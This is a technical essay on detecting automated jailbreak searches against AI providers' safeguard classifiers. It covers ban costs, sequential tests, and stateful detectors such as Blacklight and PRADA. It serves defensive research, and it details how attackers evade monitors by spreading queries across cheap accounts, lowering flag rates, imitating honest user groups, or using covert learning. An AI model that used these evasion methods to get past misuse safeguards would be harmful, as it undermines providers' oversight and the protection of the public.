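An attacker whose account is banned has to pay to replace it. Suppose a new account costs $5, the credit purchase that OpenAI requires for its lowest paid tier, and that a ban forfeits any remaining credit. Suppose also that the provider charges for blocked requests, and that each query costs a twentieth of a cent, as in the test against Anthropic. Five dollars then pays for 10,000 queries, or fewer if the ban comes before the credit runs out.

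| Share of queries flagged | Ban at 10th flag | Ban at 100th flag | Ban at 1,000th flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 22,000 accounts, $110,000 | 2,200 accounts, $11,000 | 220 accounts, $1,100 |
| One in ten | 6,600 accounts, $33,000 | 660 accounts, $3,300 | 66 accounts, $330 |
| One in a hundred | 660 accounts, $3,300 | 66 accounts, $330 | 7 accounts, $330 |

When an account lasts 10,000 queries or more, the attacker pays only for tokens, and the total stays at $330. If accounts last for fewer queries, they become the main expense. With an early ban and frequent flags, the search costs more than 300 times as much as the queries alone. An account could actually cost well over $5 if it needs a new phone number and payment card, or less than $5 if it is stolen.

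An attacker who finds queries that the classifier flags less often will need fewer accounts, unless the search grows by the same factor. If the share flagged fell from one in three to one in thirty but the search needed ten times as many queries, it would still trigger 220,000 flags and use up 22,000 accounts. The token bill would rise from $330 to $3,300.

The strictest column in the table, a lifetime limit of ten flags, would be hard to use as it stands because it would soon close many honest accounts. At the 0.05% refusal rate from Anthropic's trial on real traffic, a customer who sends 10,000 queries a day would reach ten flags in two days on average.

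The provider could instead act when a customer has ten flags within any 1,000 queries. A typical customer would average half a flag in that span, and a search with one query in three flagged would have more than 300. Even a search with one query in a hundred flagged would average ten, and over hundreds of thousands of queries it would almost certainly reach the threshold.

A limit of this kind doesn't affect most high-volume customers, which is its main advantage over a lower rate limit. It does burden security researchers and safety evaluators, who tend to trigger flags in clusters when they work on a sensitive problem. The provider would need an approval process for them, or at least a human review before the ban. It could slow or suspend the account during the review so that the delay doesn't give an attacker more time.

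Rate limits on new accounts are more useful when combined with bans. If the provider closes an account after 10,000 queries and limits its replacement to 50 queries a minute, the replacement lasts more than three hours instead of ten minutes. An attacker can make up the lost speed by running more accounts in parallel, but that gives the provider more simultaneous accounts to link to each other. If accounts last only 30 queries, the rate limit hardly matters, because the attacker spends far longer opening each account than using it.

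### From accounts to deterrence

Whether needing 22,000 accounts, or 220, would stop attackers depends on who they are and how much effort they will spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one way to assess this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The one in this paper starts with a safeguard evaluation, which measures how long people take to find a way past the safeguards.

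The measurement then goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The developer first estimates how much harm would occur if the AI assistant were not available. For attackers who do have the assistant, a "time-cost curve" represents the effort that misuse takes, and a distribution of "willingness to pay" represents how much effort different attackers would accept. Safeguards shift the curve by making misuse take longer. The developer combines the new curve with the distribution to get the remaining risk, then subtracts the risk that existed without the assistant to get the risk the assistant adds. Harm can be measured as expected deaths a year, financial damage or something else.

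Bans can be included here as extra time the attacker must spend. For illustration, suppose that opening an account takes the attacker ten minutes. The 22,000 accounts would then take about 3,700 hours, or around two years of full-time work, the 2,200 accounts 370 hours, and the 220 accounts 37 hours. Suppose also that of a hundred would-be attackers, 60 give up if bans add more than 100 hours of work, another 30 give up at 1,000 hours, and the other ten would accept 10,000. Then 37 hours would deter nobody, 370 hours would deter 60 attackers, and 3,700 hours would deter 90.

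These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how rate limits and bans differ. A rate limit that stretches the search from 11 hours to nine days adds almost no work for the attacker, because the program runs unattended. In this example it would deter only people in a hurry. A ban forces the attacker to work to get a new account, at least until software or a supplier can provide accounts automatically. If that cut the work from ten minutes an account to ten seconds, 22,000 accounts would take only 61 hours, and none of the hundred attackers would give up.

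The ten most persistent attackers may also be the most capable, so deterring the other 90 could remove much less than 90% of the expected harm. It helps to compare the remaining harm with what would happen without the assistant, since some of those ten might succeed anyway and so add little to the uplift. The developer still has to estimate how many persistent attackers there are and how long they would keep trying. Red-teaming can show how long a safeguard takes to defeat, but it provides little evidence of how patient people who haven't yet tried would be.

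## What theory says about detecting a search

At the 0.05% refusal rate from Anthropic's trial on real traffic, an honest account that sends 100 queries gets 0.05 flags on average. If each query is independently flagged with the same probability, the chance that the account gets five or more flags is about 2.3 in a billion. A provider that checked a million such accounts for five or more flags would expect about 0.002 false alarms.

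Suppose a search triggers a flag on one query in ten. An attacker who sends 100 queries from one account would get at least five flags about 98% of the time. A provider that used five flags as its threshold would catch nearly all such accounts and almost no others.

Suppose the attacker sends the same 100 queries from 100 accounts, one query each, while a million honest accounts also send one query each. The search still triggers about ten flags, but the honest accounts trigger about 500. Only one flagged account in 51 belongs to the attacker, and because no account has more than one flag, the flags alone don't show which accounts are the attacker's.

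The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but in only one does the provider know that the 100 queries came from one party. The provider therefore has to link accounts to trace the flags to anyone. Even partial linkage helps a great deal. In the table, the provider groups the attacker's accounts together but also groups unrelated honest users by mistake.

| Accounts in each group | Flags needed for an alarm | Expected false alarms | Expected alarms on the attacker |
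|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 10 of 100 accounts |
| 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.6 of 10 groups |
| 100 | 5 | 0.00002 | 0.98 of 1 group |

With groups of only ten, most alarms are already correct.

Researchers faced the same difficulty in detecting break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector's performance. The reason is Bayes' rule, under which the odds that a flagged account is an attacker's equal the odds before the flag, multiplied by how many times more likely a flag is from an attacker than from an honest customer. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 10,000, and a flag is 200 times more likely from the search (10% against 0.05%), so the odds rise to 1 to 50. A classifier that flagged every query in the search would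 raise them only to 1 to 5. To raise them further, the provider would have to reduce false alarms or wait for more flags.

Ignoring every flag would make the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to flags.

### Adding up evidence query by query

Sequential testing is a precise way to wait. The provider keeps a running score for each account and updates it after every query. Let p₁ be the share of a search's queries that the classifier flags, and p₀ the share of an honest customer's. The score is

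S = (flagged queries) × ln(p₁/p₀) + (unflagged queries) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With p₁ at 10% and p₀ at 0.05%, each flag adds 5.3 and each unflagged query subtracts 0.105.

The provider chooses two error rates, the chance α of accusing an honest account and the chance β of clearing an attacker's. It raises an alarm when the score reaches about ln((1 − β)/α), and clears the account when the score falls to about ln(β/(1 − α)). If α is one in a million and β is 1%, the thresholds are 13.8 and −4.6. A short run might look like this:

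| Query | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Not flagged | −0.6 |
| 7 | Flagged | 4.7 |
| 8–17 | Not flagged | 3.6 |
| 18 | Flagged | 8.9 |
| 19–29 | Not flagged | 7.8 |
| 30 | Flagged | 13.1 |
| 31–36 | Not flagged | 12.4 |
| 37 | Flagged | 17.7, alarm |

An honest account with no flags reaches −4.6 after 44 queries. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this test in the 1940s, and no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The average number of queries before an alarm is roughly the upper threshold divided by D, the average amount that one query from the search adds to the score:

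D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here D is about 0.44, so the search lasts about 32 queries. The true average is a little higher because the last flag usually makes the score overshoot the threshold.

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) is a precedent from computer security. It used that test to detect attackers who probe network addresses for vulnerable machines. In practice, the test needed only four or five connection attempts to identify a scanner.

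A provider can't stop watching an account after 44 clean queries, because an attacker could start the search on the 45th. A common variant of the test keeps running and never lets the score fall below zero. Honest accounts then cause occasional false alarms for as long as they stay open. With the threshold at 13.8, the theoretical limit is an average of one false alarm per million honest queries. At the 600,000 queries a minute assumed earlier for OpenAI's API, that could mean up to 860 false alarms a day.

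The provider can fix this by raising the threshold from 13.8 to 20.7. This reduces the limit on false alarms a thousandfold, to less than one a day, and lets the search run only about 16 queries longer, 48 instead of 32. Scale is therefore a much smaller obstacle to a provider that accumulates evidence than to one that reacts to single flags. But the test needs several queries from an account to trigger an alarm, because a single query can't score above 5.3.

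### Honest flags that cluster

These calculations assume that every honest customer has the same chance of being flagged, which is surely false. A biologist who asks about viruses all day will trigger a classifier for biological weapons more often than a shop that uses the model to write product descriptions. The 0.05% figure is an average over both kinds of customer.

In an extreme case, 1% of honest accounts might have a flag rate of 5% while the rest have no flags at all, which keeps the average at 0.05%. Each account in the first group has a 56% chance of reaching five flags in 100 queries. Among a million accounts, the provider would expect about 5,600 false alarms, compared with 0.002 if every account had the average rate. If the rate in the first group were only 1%, the provider would still expect about 34.

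The provider could compare biologists with other biologists. If it set p₀ to 5% for them, each flag would be much weaker evidence of a search, and a search on such an account would run for about 670 queries before the provider detected it, instead of 32. That is about a thousandth of the 660,000 queries that UK AISI's search took against Anthropic's classifiers. Because a search takes so many queries, the provider can wait for more evidence before acting against unusual customers, as long as it can tell who they are. But an attacker could pose as a biologist to get the more lenient test.

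Flags on honest customers also cluster in time. A customer whose question is refused may reword it four times and collect five flags in two minutes. The formula counts them as five independent pieces of evidence, although they all come from one misunderstanding. The provider could count a series of rewordings as a single flag. But a search also consists largely of rewordings, so this would discard much of the evidence against an attacker.

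### An attacker who lowers the flag rate

An adaptive attacker can try to send queries that the classifier flags less often. But if the only feedback is whether the classifier blocked a query, as in UK AISI's search, the attacker learns less from each query when blocks are rare. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. If the classifier blocks 10% of queries, each answer carries at most 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% it carries at most 0.08.

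This illustrative table assumes that a search with 10% of its queries flagged takes 660,000 queries, and that any other version of the search needs the same total information. It also assumes the alarm threshold of 13.8, UK AISI's price of $0.0005 per query, and an immediate ban after each alarm.

| Share of search flagged | Queries before an alarm | Total queries | Query bill | Accounts used up |
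|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 7 | 340,000 | $170 | 46,000 |
| One in ten | 32 | 660,000 | $330 | 21,000 |
| One in a hundred | 670 | 3.8 million | $1,900 | 5,700 |
| One in a thousand | 71,000 | 27 million | $14,000 | 380 |

The search in the last row needs far fewer accounts than the one in the first, but it takes 19 days at 1,000 queries a minute, which may be long enough for human reviewers to catch up. Real search programs waste most of the information they get, so the actual tradeoff between accounts and time could be better or worse for the attacker than these figures suggest.

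The table also makes detection look easier than it is, because the provider has to choose p₁ without knowing how often the classifier flags the search. A test designed for a flag rate of 10% would miss a search flagged at 0.1%, because the score would drift downwards. The provider can run one test for each plausible rate. With four tests, it has to raise each threshold by only 1.4 to keep the same overall limit on false alarms.

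The closer the attacker gets to the honest flag rate, the harder detection becomes, but a long search has to get very close. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, derives a square-root law for attackers who copy a model. Over n queries, such an attacker can exceed the honest number of useful queries by only about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

before a test with false-alarm rate α can detect it, where p is the share of honest queries that would be useful to the copier. In Khilar's data, p was 1.48%, which left room for about 51 extra useful queries among nearly 20,000 sent over twelve weeks.

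The same mathematics applies to flags. If p, the rate at which honest traffic is flagged, is 0.05% and α is one in a million, a search of 660,000 queries could trigger about 95 flags beyond the 330 expected from honest traffic without being detected. A search ten times as long could trigger about 300 beyond the expected 3,300. The allowance grows more slowly than the search does, so an attacker whose flag rate is too high can't stay hidden just by being patient. But the law applies only if the provider knows which accounts to watch.

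### Comparing queries with stored ones

A provider can also look for similar queries, whether or not the classifier flagged them. Stateful detection compares each new query with stored ones and treats a close match as a sign of attack. A looser definition of "close" catches more attackers but also wrongly flags more honest customers.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to put a formal limit on this trade-off for image classifiers. In their main theorem, the attacker adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel value of a natural image. The detector reduces each image to a list of numbers, its features, and reports a match when two lists are close enough. The theorem assumes that if two images are a distance r apart, their features are at least K₁r and at most K₂r apart, for some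 fixed K₁ and K₂.

Under these assumptions, the detection rate can't exceed the probability that

length of the noise ≤ (K₂/K₁) × M/(1 − f)

where M is the average distance between two natural images and f is the false-positive rate. The reasoning is that few false positives require a strict definition of a match, and a strict definition lets more noisy copies escape.

This limit is real but loose. When f is near zero, reducing it further barely changes the right-hand side. Changing f from 1% to 0.1% lowers that side by less than 1%. The limit falls well below 100% only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated images, and few attackers would change an image that much between queries. A simpler theorem in the paper, for a detector that rounds pixel values, hardly restricts detection on an image with thousands of values unless the noise is enormous. The paper's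 measurements are better evidence for the trade-off than its theorems.

The theorem's false-positive rate is the chance that two natural images match each other, but a provider compares each new query with everything in its store, so false matches become more likely as the store grows. At 600,000 queries a minute, a store of a billion queries holds roughly a day's traffic. To keep false matches below 0.05% of queries with a store that size, the chance that any two honest queries match would have to be below one in two trillion. With a separate store of 10,000 queries for each account, that chance could be as high as one in twenty million.

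Separate stores therefore make detection much easier, but they work only if the attacker stays on one account. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) notes that some stateful defences assume that the defender can consistently link queries to identifiable actors and that these actors collaborate little or not at all. A single store for all customers avoids this assumption because similar queries match even when they come from different accounts. However, the provider must then either accept far more chance matches or define similarity so strictly that an attacker can more easily avoid a match.

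Hooda and colleagues also argue that avoiding matches makes an attacker's search worse. The attacker adds noise to estimate which direction to change the image in, and larger noise makes the estimate less useful. Their theorem gives a minimum for the chance of a good estimate, and this minimum falls as the noise grows. That doesn't prove the chance itself falls, and with ten or more noise samples the minimum is above 99.9% whatever the size of the noise. The measurements are again more convincing, because directions estimated with larger noise did less to fool the classifier.

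The general trade-off applies to search against a language model's safeguards, since it affects any detector with an adjustable similarity threshold, but none of these theorems carries over directly. An attacker can't add Gaussian noise to text as they could to an image's pixels, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Honest queries are also much more alike than photographs, because thousands of requests from the same product may share a long template.

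### Accounts that the provider cannot link

A provider that cannot link queries to one another can still compare the rate of flags across all its traffic with past rates. At 600,000 honest queries a minute, a classifier with a 0.05% false-positive rate produces 300 flags a minute. A search that sends 1,000 queries a minute and has one in ten flagged adds 100 more. The provider could see that something was wrong even if the attacker used a new account for every query, though it would not know whom to ban. At 50 queries a minute, the search adds only five flags, which ordinary variation would probably hide.

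Other tests compare the topics of queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests a batch of traffic for a shift from the usual mix of topics. Its detection rate fell to 59% when attackers sent 5% of the queries. In the example above, the faster search makes up less than 0.2% of the queries.

Khilar examines what a provider could learn from queries alone if an attacker had removed every other link between accounts. Detection is difficult because honest customers also act in groups. Students ask about the same homework, and companies run the same script from several accounts. A provider can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive honest group in the same week.

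One of Khilar's propositions gives an exact limit on the probability of detecting a campaign that looks just like an honest group. Suppose such a group appears in 5% of weeks. A test that catches the campaign with probability P also flags the honest group with probability P, so it gives false alarms in at least 5% × P of weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, P can't exceed 20%. In general, the limit is the tolerated false-alarm rate divided by how often the honest group appears. The proof requires that the group's queries follow the same joint probability distribution as the attacker's and don't depend on the rest of the week's traffic.

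This limit applies whatever the attacker wants, so it also covers extended search. The honest users whose queries are most likely to look like an attacker's are authorised testers and safety evaluators. A list of approved testers and evaluators lets the provider get around the limit, because it adds information that isn't in the queries.

A second proposition is that the more honest groups there are, the more distinctive a campaign has to be to be detected. If five honest groups appear in an average week and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the campaign has to be more distinctive than all but about 0.2% of honest groups. This assumes that the groups are independent, but Khilar's own data contradicted that assumption for one of the main scores, so the proposition is only a rough guide.

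When a campaign differs from honest traffic, Wald's result applies to whole weeks as well as single queries. The best test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where D now measures how much a week with the campaign differs from a week without it. With α at 1%, a D of 0.5 means about nine weeks and a D of 0.1 means about 46. An attacker who imitates honest customers therefore delays detection but doesn't prevent it, as long as some difference remains and the campaign continues.

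That is less comforting for a provider worried about extended search, because copying a model can take months, while a search that takes 11 hours may end before the first weekly test. The provider could test every hour, but each test would cover fewer queries and so have less evidence. Khilar also found no detector that worked reliably when attackers controlled 2.5% or less of the accounts, and a search on a big API would need far less than 2.5%.

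The one way to get evidence that honest traffic can't imitate by chance is for the provider to slow a suspected group of accounts at random times and check whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, a consistent response is unlikely to be a coincidence. But in Khilar's simulations, honest teams that automatically switched to backup accounts also triggered this test 82–98% of the time. The test is also slow, since twelve weekly rounds would take a quarter of a year.

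### Learners that no observer can detect

For some tasks, cryptography lets an attacker hide even when all the queries come from one account. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) starts with the example of a biologist whose experiments are visible to everyone in the lab. She wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity without the others learning it too.

In the formal model, a learner chooses inputs to an unknown function and sees the outputs, while an observer sees both. The learning is covert if it meets two conditions. First, the learner must end up with a good approximation of the function. Second, an efficient program must be able to imitate the whole record of inputs and outputs, using only random examples, so well that no efficient observer can distinguish the imitation from the real record. Such an observer therefore learns nothing from the queries that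 it couldn't have learned from random examples.

Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learners exist for noisy parity functions and decision trees. A noisy parity function outputs whether a hidden selection of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones, and its output is sometimes wrong. A decision tree determines its output through a series of tests on the input. In both cases, the learner disguises its queries as random bit strings and keeps the key needed to interpret the outputs.

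The proofs assume that "learning parity with noise" is hard, meaning that no efficient program can recover the hidden selection from random inputs and answers, some of which are wrong. The result for decision trees needs a stronger form of this assumption.

Canetti and Karchmer point out that covert learners would defeat defences against model copying that rely on watching a customer's queries, because no efficient monitor could use the queries to find out what the learner was trying to learn. This applies to particular kinds of model and doesn't imply that every copier can hide. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) explains that covert learning is meaningful only where learning from random examples is computationally hard, because otherwise the observer could learn the function from them too.

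A covert learner's queries look like random inputs, so they blend in only if honest customers also send random inputs. Honest customers might do this with a service that classifies strings of measurements, but a customer who sent random strings to a language model would stand out immediately.

The theorems do not cover search against a language model's safeguards. Nobody has shown that a safeguard classifier for ordinary language belongs to either family of functions. The attacker also needs an input that conveys a harmful request to the model, which rules out random strings. The provider runs the classifier, so it sees every flag the search triggers.

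A future theorem could cover a more realistic case, but an attacker whose only feedback was the classifier's decision would still need many queries to stay hidden. To match honest users' flag rate of 0.05%, the attacker would have to search using answers that carry at most 0.006 bits each. On the same assumptions as the earlier table, the search would take about 50 million queries, cost $25,000, and run for five weeks at 1,000 queries a minute.

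## Experiments on image classifiers, where the idea began

Researchers first developed stateful detection to protect image classifiers, models that label pictures, for example as "dog" or "truck". Pixel changes too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label, and a picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. An attacker with only API access must find one by extended search, changing the picture a little between queries. Because the finished picture has to look like the original, many of the queries are nearly identical.

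### One account at a time

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and Marchal, 2018) described an early method for detecting customers who were trying to copy a model. It measures the distances between an account's queries, which roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary customer, and raises an alarm when they depart from that curve. It detected every earlier copying attack with no false positives. Chen and colleagues argued that an attacker who knew about the test could get around it.

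Their own 2019 detector looks for queries that are too close together. It handles each account separately:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each picture into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it to give similar numbers to a picture and to a shifted, rotated or brightened copy.
2. The detector stores these numbers with those from the account's earlier queries.
3. For each new query, it finds the 50 closest stored queries and averages their distances from the new one.
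4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm and clears the store. The provider closes the account, either at once or after a random delay that hides which query caused the alarm.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with three neighbours instead of 50. The detector stores the first three queries and starts checking for attacks with the fourth. Suppose the fourth is at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the others, and the threshold is 5. The average distance is 2, which is below the threshold, so the detector raises an alarm. If the average had been 6, it would have stored the fourth query and compared the fifth with the nearest three of the four stored queries.

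Zheng and colleagues used the detector against attackers who make a hosted classifier do another job, such as sorting medical images. It also worked against them, though less well when they did most of the preparation on a different model. The detector therefore seems to respond to trial and error, whatever the attacker's goal.

Chen and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures. They used two standard search methods, NES and the Boundary Attack, and several versions adapted to avoid detection. The table includes the most effective of these.

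| Search | Success rate | Average queries | Average alarms | Share of possible alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 100% |
| NES, adapted to avoid detection | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 37% |

The last column follows from the design. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one, and it starts again after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm for every 51 queries. It raised alarms at nearly that rate against the standard searches, but one for every 138 queries against the adapted search. A simpler version that compared pixels directly, without the encoder, raised only 12 alarms against the adapted search instead of 97.

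The searches usually succeeded because the detector only raises the attacker's costs and doesn't block queries. If each account costs $5, as assumed earlier, the adapted search would cost an extra $485 per adversarial example.

The 0.1% false-positive rate that Chen and colleagues chose applies when someone sends the classifier's training pictures in random order. Those pictures are mostly unrelated, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a similarity detector would flag honest customers who send similar pictures, the ones it is most likely to flag by mistake.

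Storage was cheap. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute at the time, so a customer could send at most 10.8 million in 100 hours. Storing 256 numbers for each query would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about $0.14 a month, and most customers would need far less.

An attacker can evade the detector by finding an adversarial example on a similar model and sending only the finished picture, which leaves no sequence of queries to detect. Chen and colleagues suggested combining their detector with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples.

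### Comparing queries across accounts

Attackers can defeat per-account detectors by using several accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that such attackers succeeded against Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector in 78% to 100% of attempts. Chen and colleagues had relied on replacement accounts being expensive, but *Blacklight* assumed that accounts were cheap.

Blacklight therefore keeps a single store of queries for all customers. The older detectors could in principle do the same by treating all customers as one account, but they would be far too slow. The final version of *Blacklight* (2022) reports that checking one query against a million stored ones would take the 2019 detector 12 seconds and PRADA 3.4 seconds. The classifier takes only a twentieth of a second to label a small picture.

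Blacklight is faster because it reduces each picture to a compact fingerprint. It first rounds the pixel values, which removes very small changes. Then it slides a short window along the row of values and turns the contents of each window into a hash, a code that is practically impossible to reverse. A CIFAR-10 picture produces about 3,000 hashes, and Blacklight keeps the 50 with the highest numerical values.

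Hashes behave like random numbers, so these 50 are in effect a random sample, but the same picture always produces the same one. Two pictures that differ in only a few places share most of their hashes and therefore most of their fingerprints. If a new query shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored query, Blacklight rejects it. Secret random values in the rounding and hashing make it hard for an attacker to predict a fingerprint.

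Li and colleagues had Blacklight reject queries instead of banning accounts, partly because an honest customer flagged by mistake then loses one answer rather than the whole account. Rejection only stops a search if the detector catches nearly every query in it. With seven of the eight search methods tested, Blacklight caught more than 96% of queries, and the first detection came after two to eight queries on average. With the eighth, the Boundary Attack, it caught about 64% on three classifiers and 95% on the fourth. No search succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries. Without it, the same methods succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10.

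A fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, so a million fit in less than two gigabytes. The check took four to eight milliseconds for a small picture. Li and colleagues expected a provider to clear the stored fingerprints every day or two. In the 2020 draft, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for a daily reset would have needed about three years to finish the fastest search.

Li and colleagues looked for false positives more thoroughly than Chen and colleagues had. They collected 80,000 pictures from Flickr for each of 20 search words. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of the pictures on average, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". It flagged 1.74% of frames from videos of celebrities.

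Both tests left out exact duplicates, which Blacklight would have flagged. In the video test, these made up 33,227 of 587,137 frames, and including them would raise the false-positive rate to about 7%. Leaving them out is reasonable for an image classifier, because an attacker normally learns nothing new by sending the same picture twice. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attacker can learn from exact repeats, and a provider would have more reason to count them.

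### Adaptive attacks and a repair in 2026

Feng and colleagues showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) that adaptive attackers could greatly weaken these detectors. Lee, Fang and Chang reran the attack on Blacklight in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It failed on small pictures, but on larger ones it succeeded 35% of the time with one search method and 55% with another. Successful searches averaged about 23,000 queries with the first method and 41,000 with the second. Without a defence, the methods needed 20,000–24,000 and 30,000–35,000 queries respectively, so Blacklight did little to lengthen the searches that got past it.

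Lee and colleagues propose a two-stage detector. The first stage groups similar queries, as Blacklight does, but with a looser definition of similarity and more randomness. This makes evasion harder but also picks up more innocent queries, such as stills from a security camera.

The second stage examines the classifier's confidence in its label. In a search, each picture depends on the answers to earlier ones, so confidence tends to drift. With camera stills, confidence goes up and down without a trend. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector uses a standard statistical test to check whether successive confidence values are related, and flags the group if they are.

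Lee and colleagues tested the detectors on 100 sequences of each of four kinds, each 50 queries long. The table shows how many sequences of larger pictures each detector flagged.

| Detector | Searches | Unrelated pictures | One picture with random noise | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
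| Two-stage detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight to ignore the camera stills made it miss more than half of the searches, while the two-stage detector missed none. This is an improvement, but the test was small. Even with no false alarms in 300 innocent sequences, the true rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms for a provider checking a million of them.

In another test, Lee and colleagues mixed searches into a stream of ordinary pictures and camera stills. They report a false-positive rate of 6% on larger pictures, compared with 42% for Blacklight. For this test, they define that rate as the share of flagged queries that were innocent. The share would be higher in real traffic, where searches are presumably much rarer than in the test.

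The attack from 2023 never succeeded against the new detector within 50,000 queries. Lee and colleagues tried it on only 20 pictures from each collection, so they could have missed a success rate of up to about 14%. They also ran it only against the first stage and didn't test an attacker who tried to avoid the drift in confidence. The new detector needs more queries than Blacklight to identify a search, about 20 on small pictures and 45 on larger ones.

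### What carries over to text

Blacklight has had one small test on text. Li and colleagues used it to protect a classifier of film reviews from three search methods. It detected at least 99.7% of the attack queries, starting with the second, and no search succeeded. It wrongly flagged 0.49% of legitimate queries, about ten times the share that Anthropic's final classifier would have refused in its trial on real traffic.

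That test favoured Blacklight, because the attacker had to keep each altered review close to the original, whereas a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any particular text. Chen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their own detector, which protects only against an attacker who starts from a specific picture. Their classifier was wrong 8% of the time, so an attacker who would accept any mistake could expect to find one after trying about 13 unrelated pictures. Good safeguards on a language model make mistakes far less often, so a search has to be long. A program that builds each attempt on the last will probably still send similar queries, but it can vary them more freely than a program altering a picture.

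Similarity is also harder to measure in text than in images. The 2019 encoder learned from a short list of changes that preserve a picture's content, such as a small rotation. Language has no comparable list, and two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word. A hash of the exact wording would miss such pairs, so researchers have begun testing detectors that compare meaning.

Legitimate software can cause false alarms. Suppose a shop's customer-service program sends the same 900 words of instructions with every 100-word question. Any two queries would share about 90% of their text and, with Blacklight's method, roughly 45 of their 50 hashes, so Blacklight would reject every query after the first. The provider could ignore text that an account sends repeatedly and compare only the rest, but this could also hide an attacker's search, which may repeat most of its text too.

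The second stage of Lee and colleagues' detector may be more useful here, because it doesn't depend on wording. A safeguard classifier typically scores how harmful an exchange looks, and the provider could check whether that score drifts over a group of similar queries. The shop's scores should stay low and show no trend, while the scores from a successful search should change as it finds better attempts. An honest customer who rewords a refused question would also produce a short drift, so the provider would need to see more than a few queries. Lee and colleagues tested the idea only on images.

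OpenAI could easily store the fingerprints. At the 600,000 queries a minute assumed earlier for its API, a day's worth would fill about 1.4 terabytes. Fingerprints might also suit business customers who don't want the provider to keep their text, since nobody can read a prompt from its hashes. They would not be completely private, because a provider that kept the secret values could still check whether a customer had sent a particular passage.

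## Experiments on language-model traffic

PRADA, the early detector for image queries, does no better than chance on text. When Liu and colleagues ran it on streams of text queries, it flagged 51.6% of innocent customers' streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams. PRADA relies on the distances between an innocent customer's queries following a normal distribution, which seems not to hold for sentences.

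Most detectors designed for text begin with a sentence encoder, the counterpart of the image encoder. It assigns similar numbers to queries with similar meanings, even if they share no words. The detectors differ mainly in how many queries they analyze together.

### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues built their detector to catch customers who copy a model by collecting its answers. It judges a window of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account or many. The provider first assembles a reference, a store of past queries that it believes are innocent. The detector takes batches from the reference and scores how much the window differs from each:

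score = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within the window) − 2 × (average similarity between the batch and the window)

If the window is a typical sample of innocent traffic, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. If one program wrote every query in the window, the average similarity might be 0.30 within the batch, 0.50 within the window and 0.25 between the two, which gives a score of 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

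The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of innocent batches and taking the score that 95% of the pairs stay below, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. This threshold should flag about 5% of innocent windows, and it flagged 5.3% when the detector compared each window with a single batch. Averaging over 20 batches removed most of the chance variation and cut the false-positive rate to 0.3%.

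The tests covered 14 pairings of attack queries with innocent ones, based on four published ways of copying a model. The detector flagged every window in which the attacker sent at least a quarter of the queries. It flagged 93.7% of windows when the attacker's share was 10%, but only 59% when it was 5%.

The drop is steep because the formula makes the score fall with the square of the attacker's share. At a share of 5%, the expected score is 1/400 of what it would be for the attacker's queries alone. Larger windows improve detection because they reduce chance variation in the score. On five of the pairings, the detection rate at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with 100-query windows to 74.4% with 1,500-query windows.

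By the same reasoning, a provider that wants to detect a share half as large needs a window four times as long. A search that sends 1,000 of the 600,000 queries a minute assumed earlier for OpenAI's API has a thirtieth of that 5% share, so the window would have to be 900 times as long, or 1.35 million queries. That is a little over two minutes of traffic, so a large provider has more than enough data. But the calculation assumes that the search's queries are as unusual as a copier's, and that innocent traffic keeps the same mix of topics from one window to the next. One big customer starting a new job could shift the mix as much as the search does.

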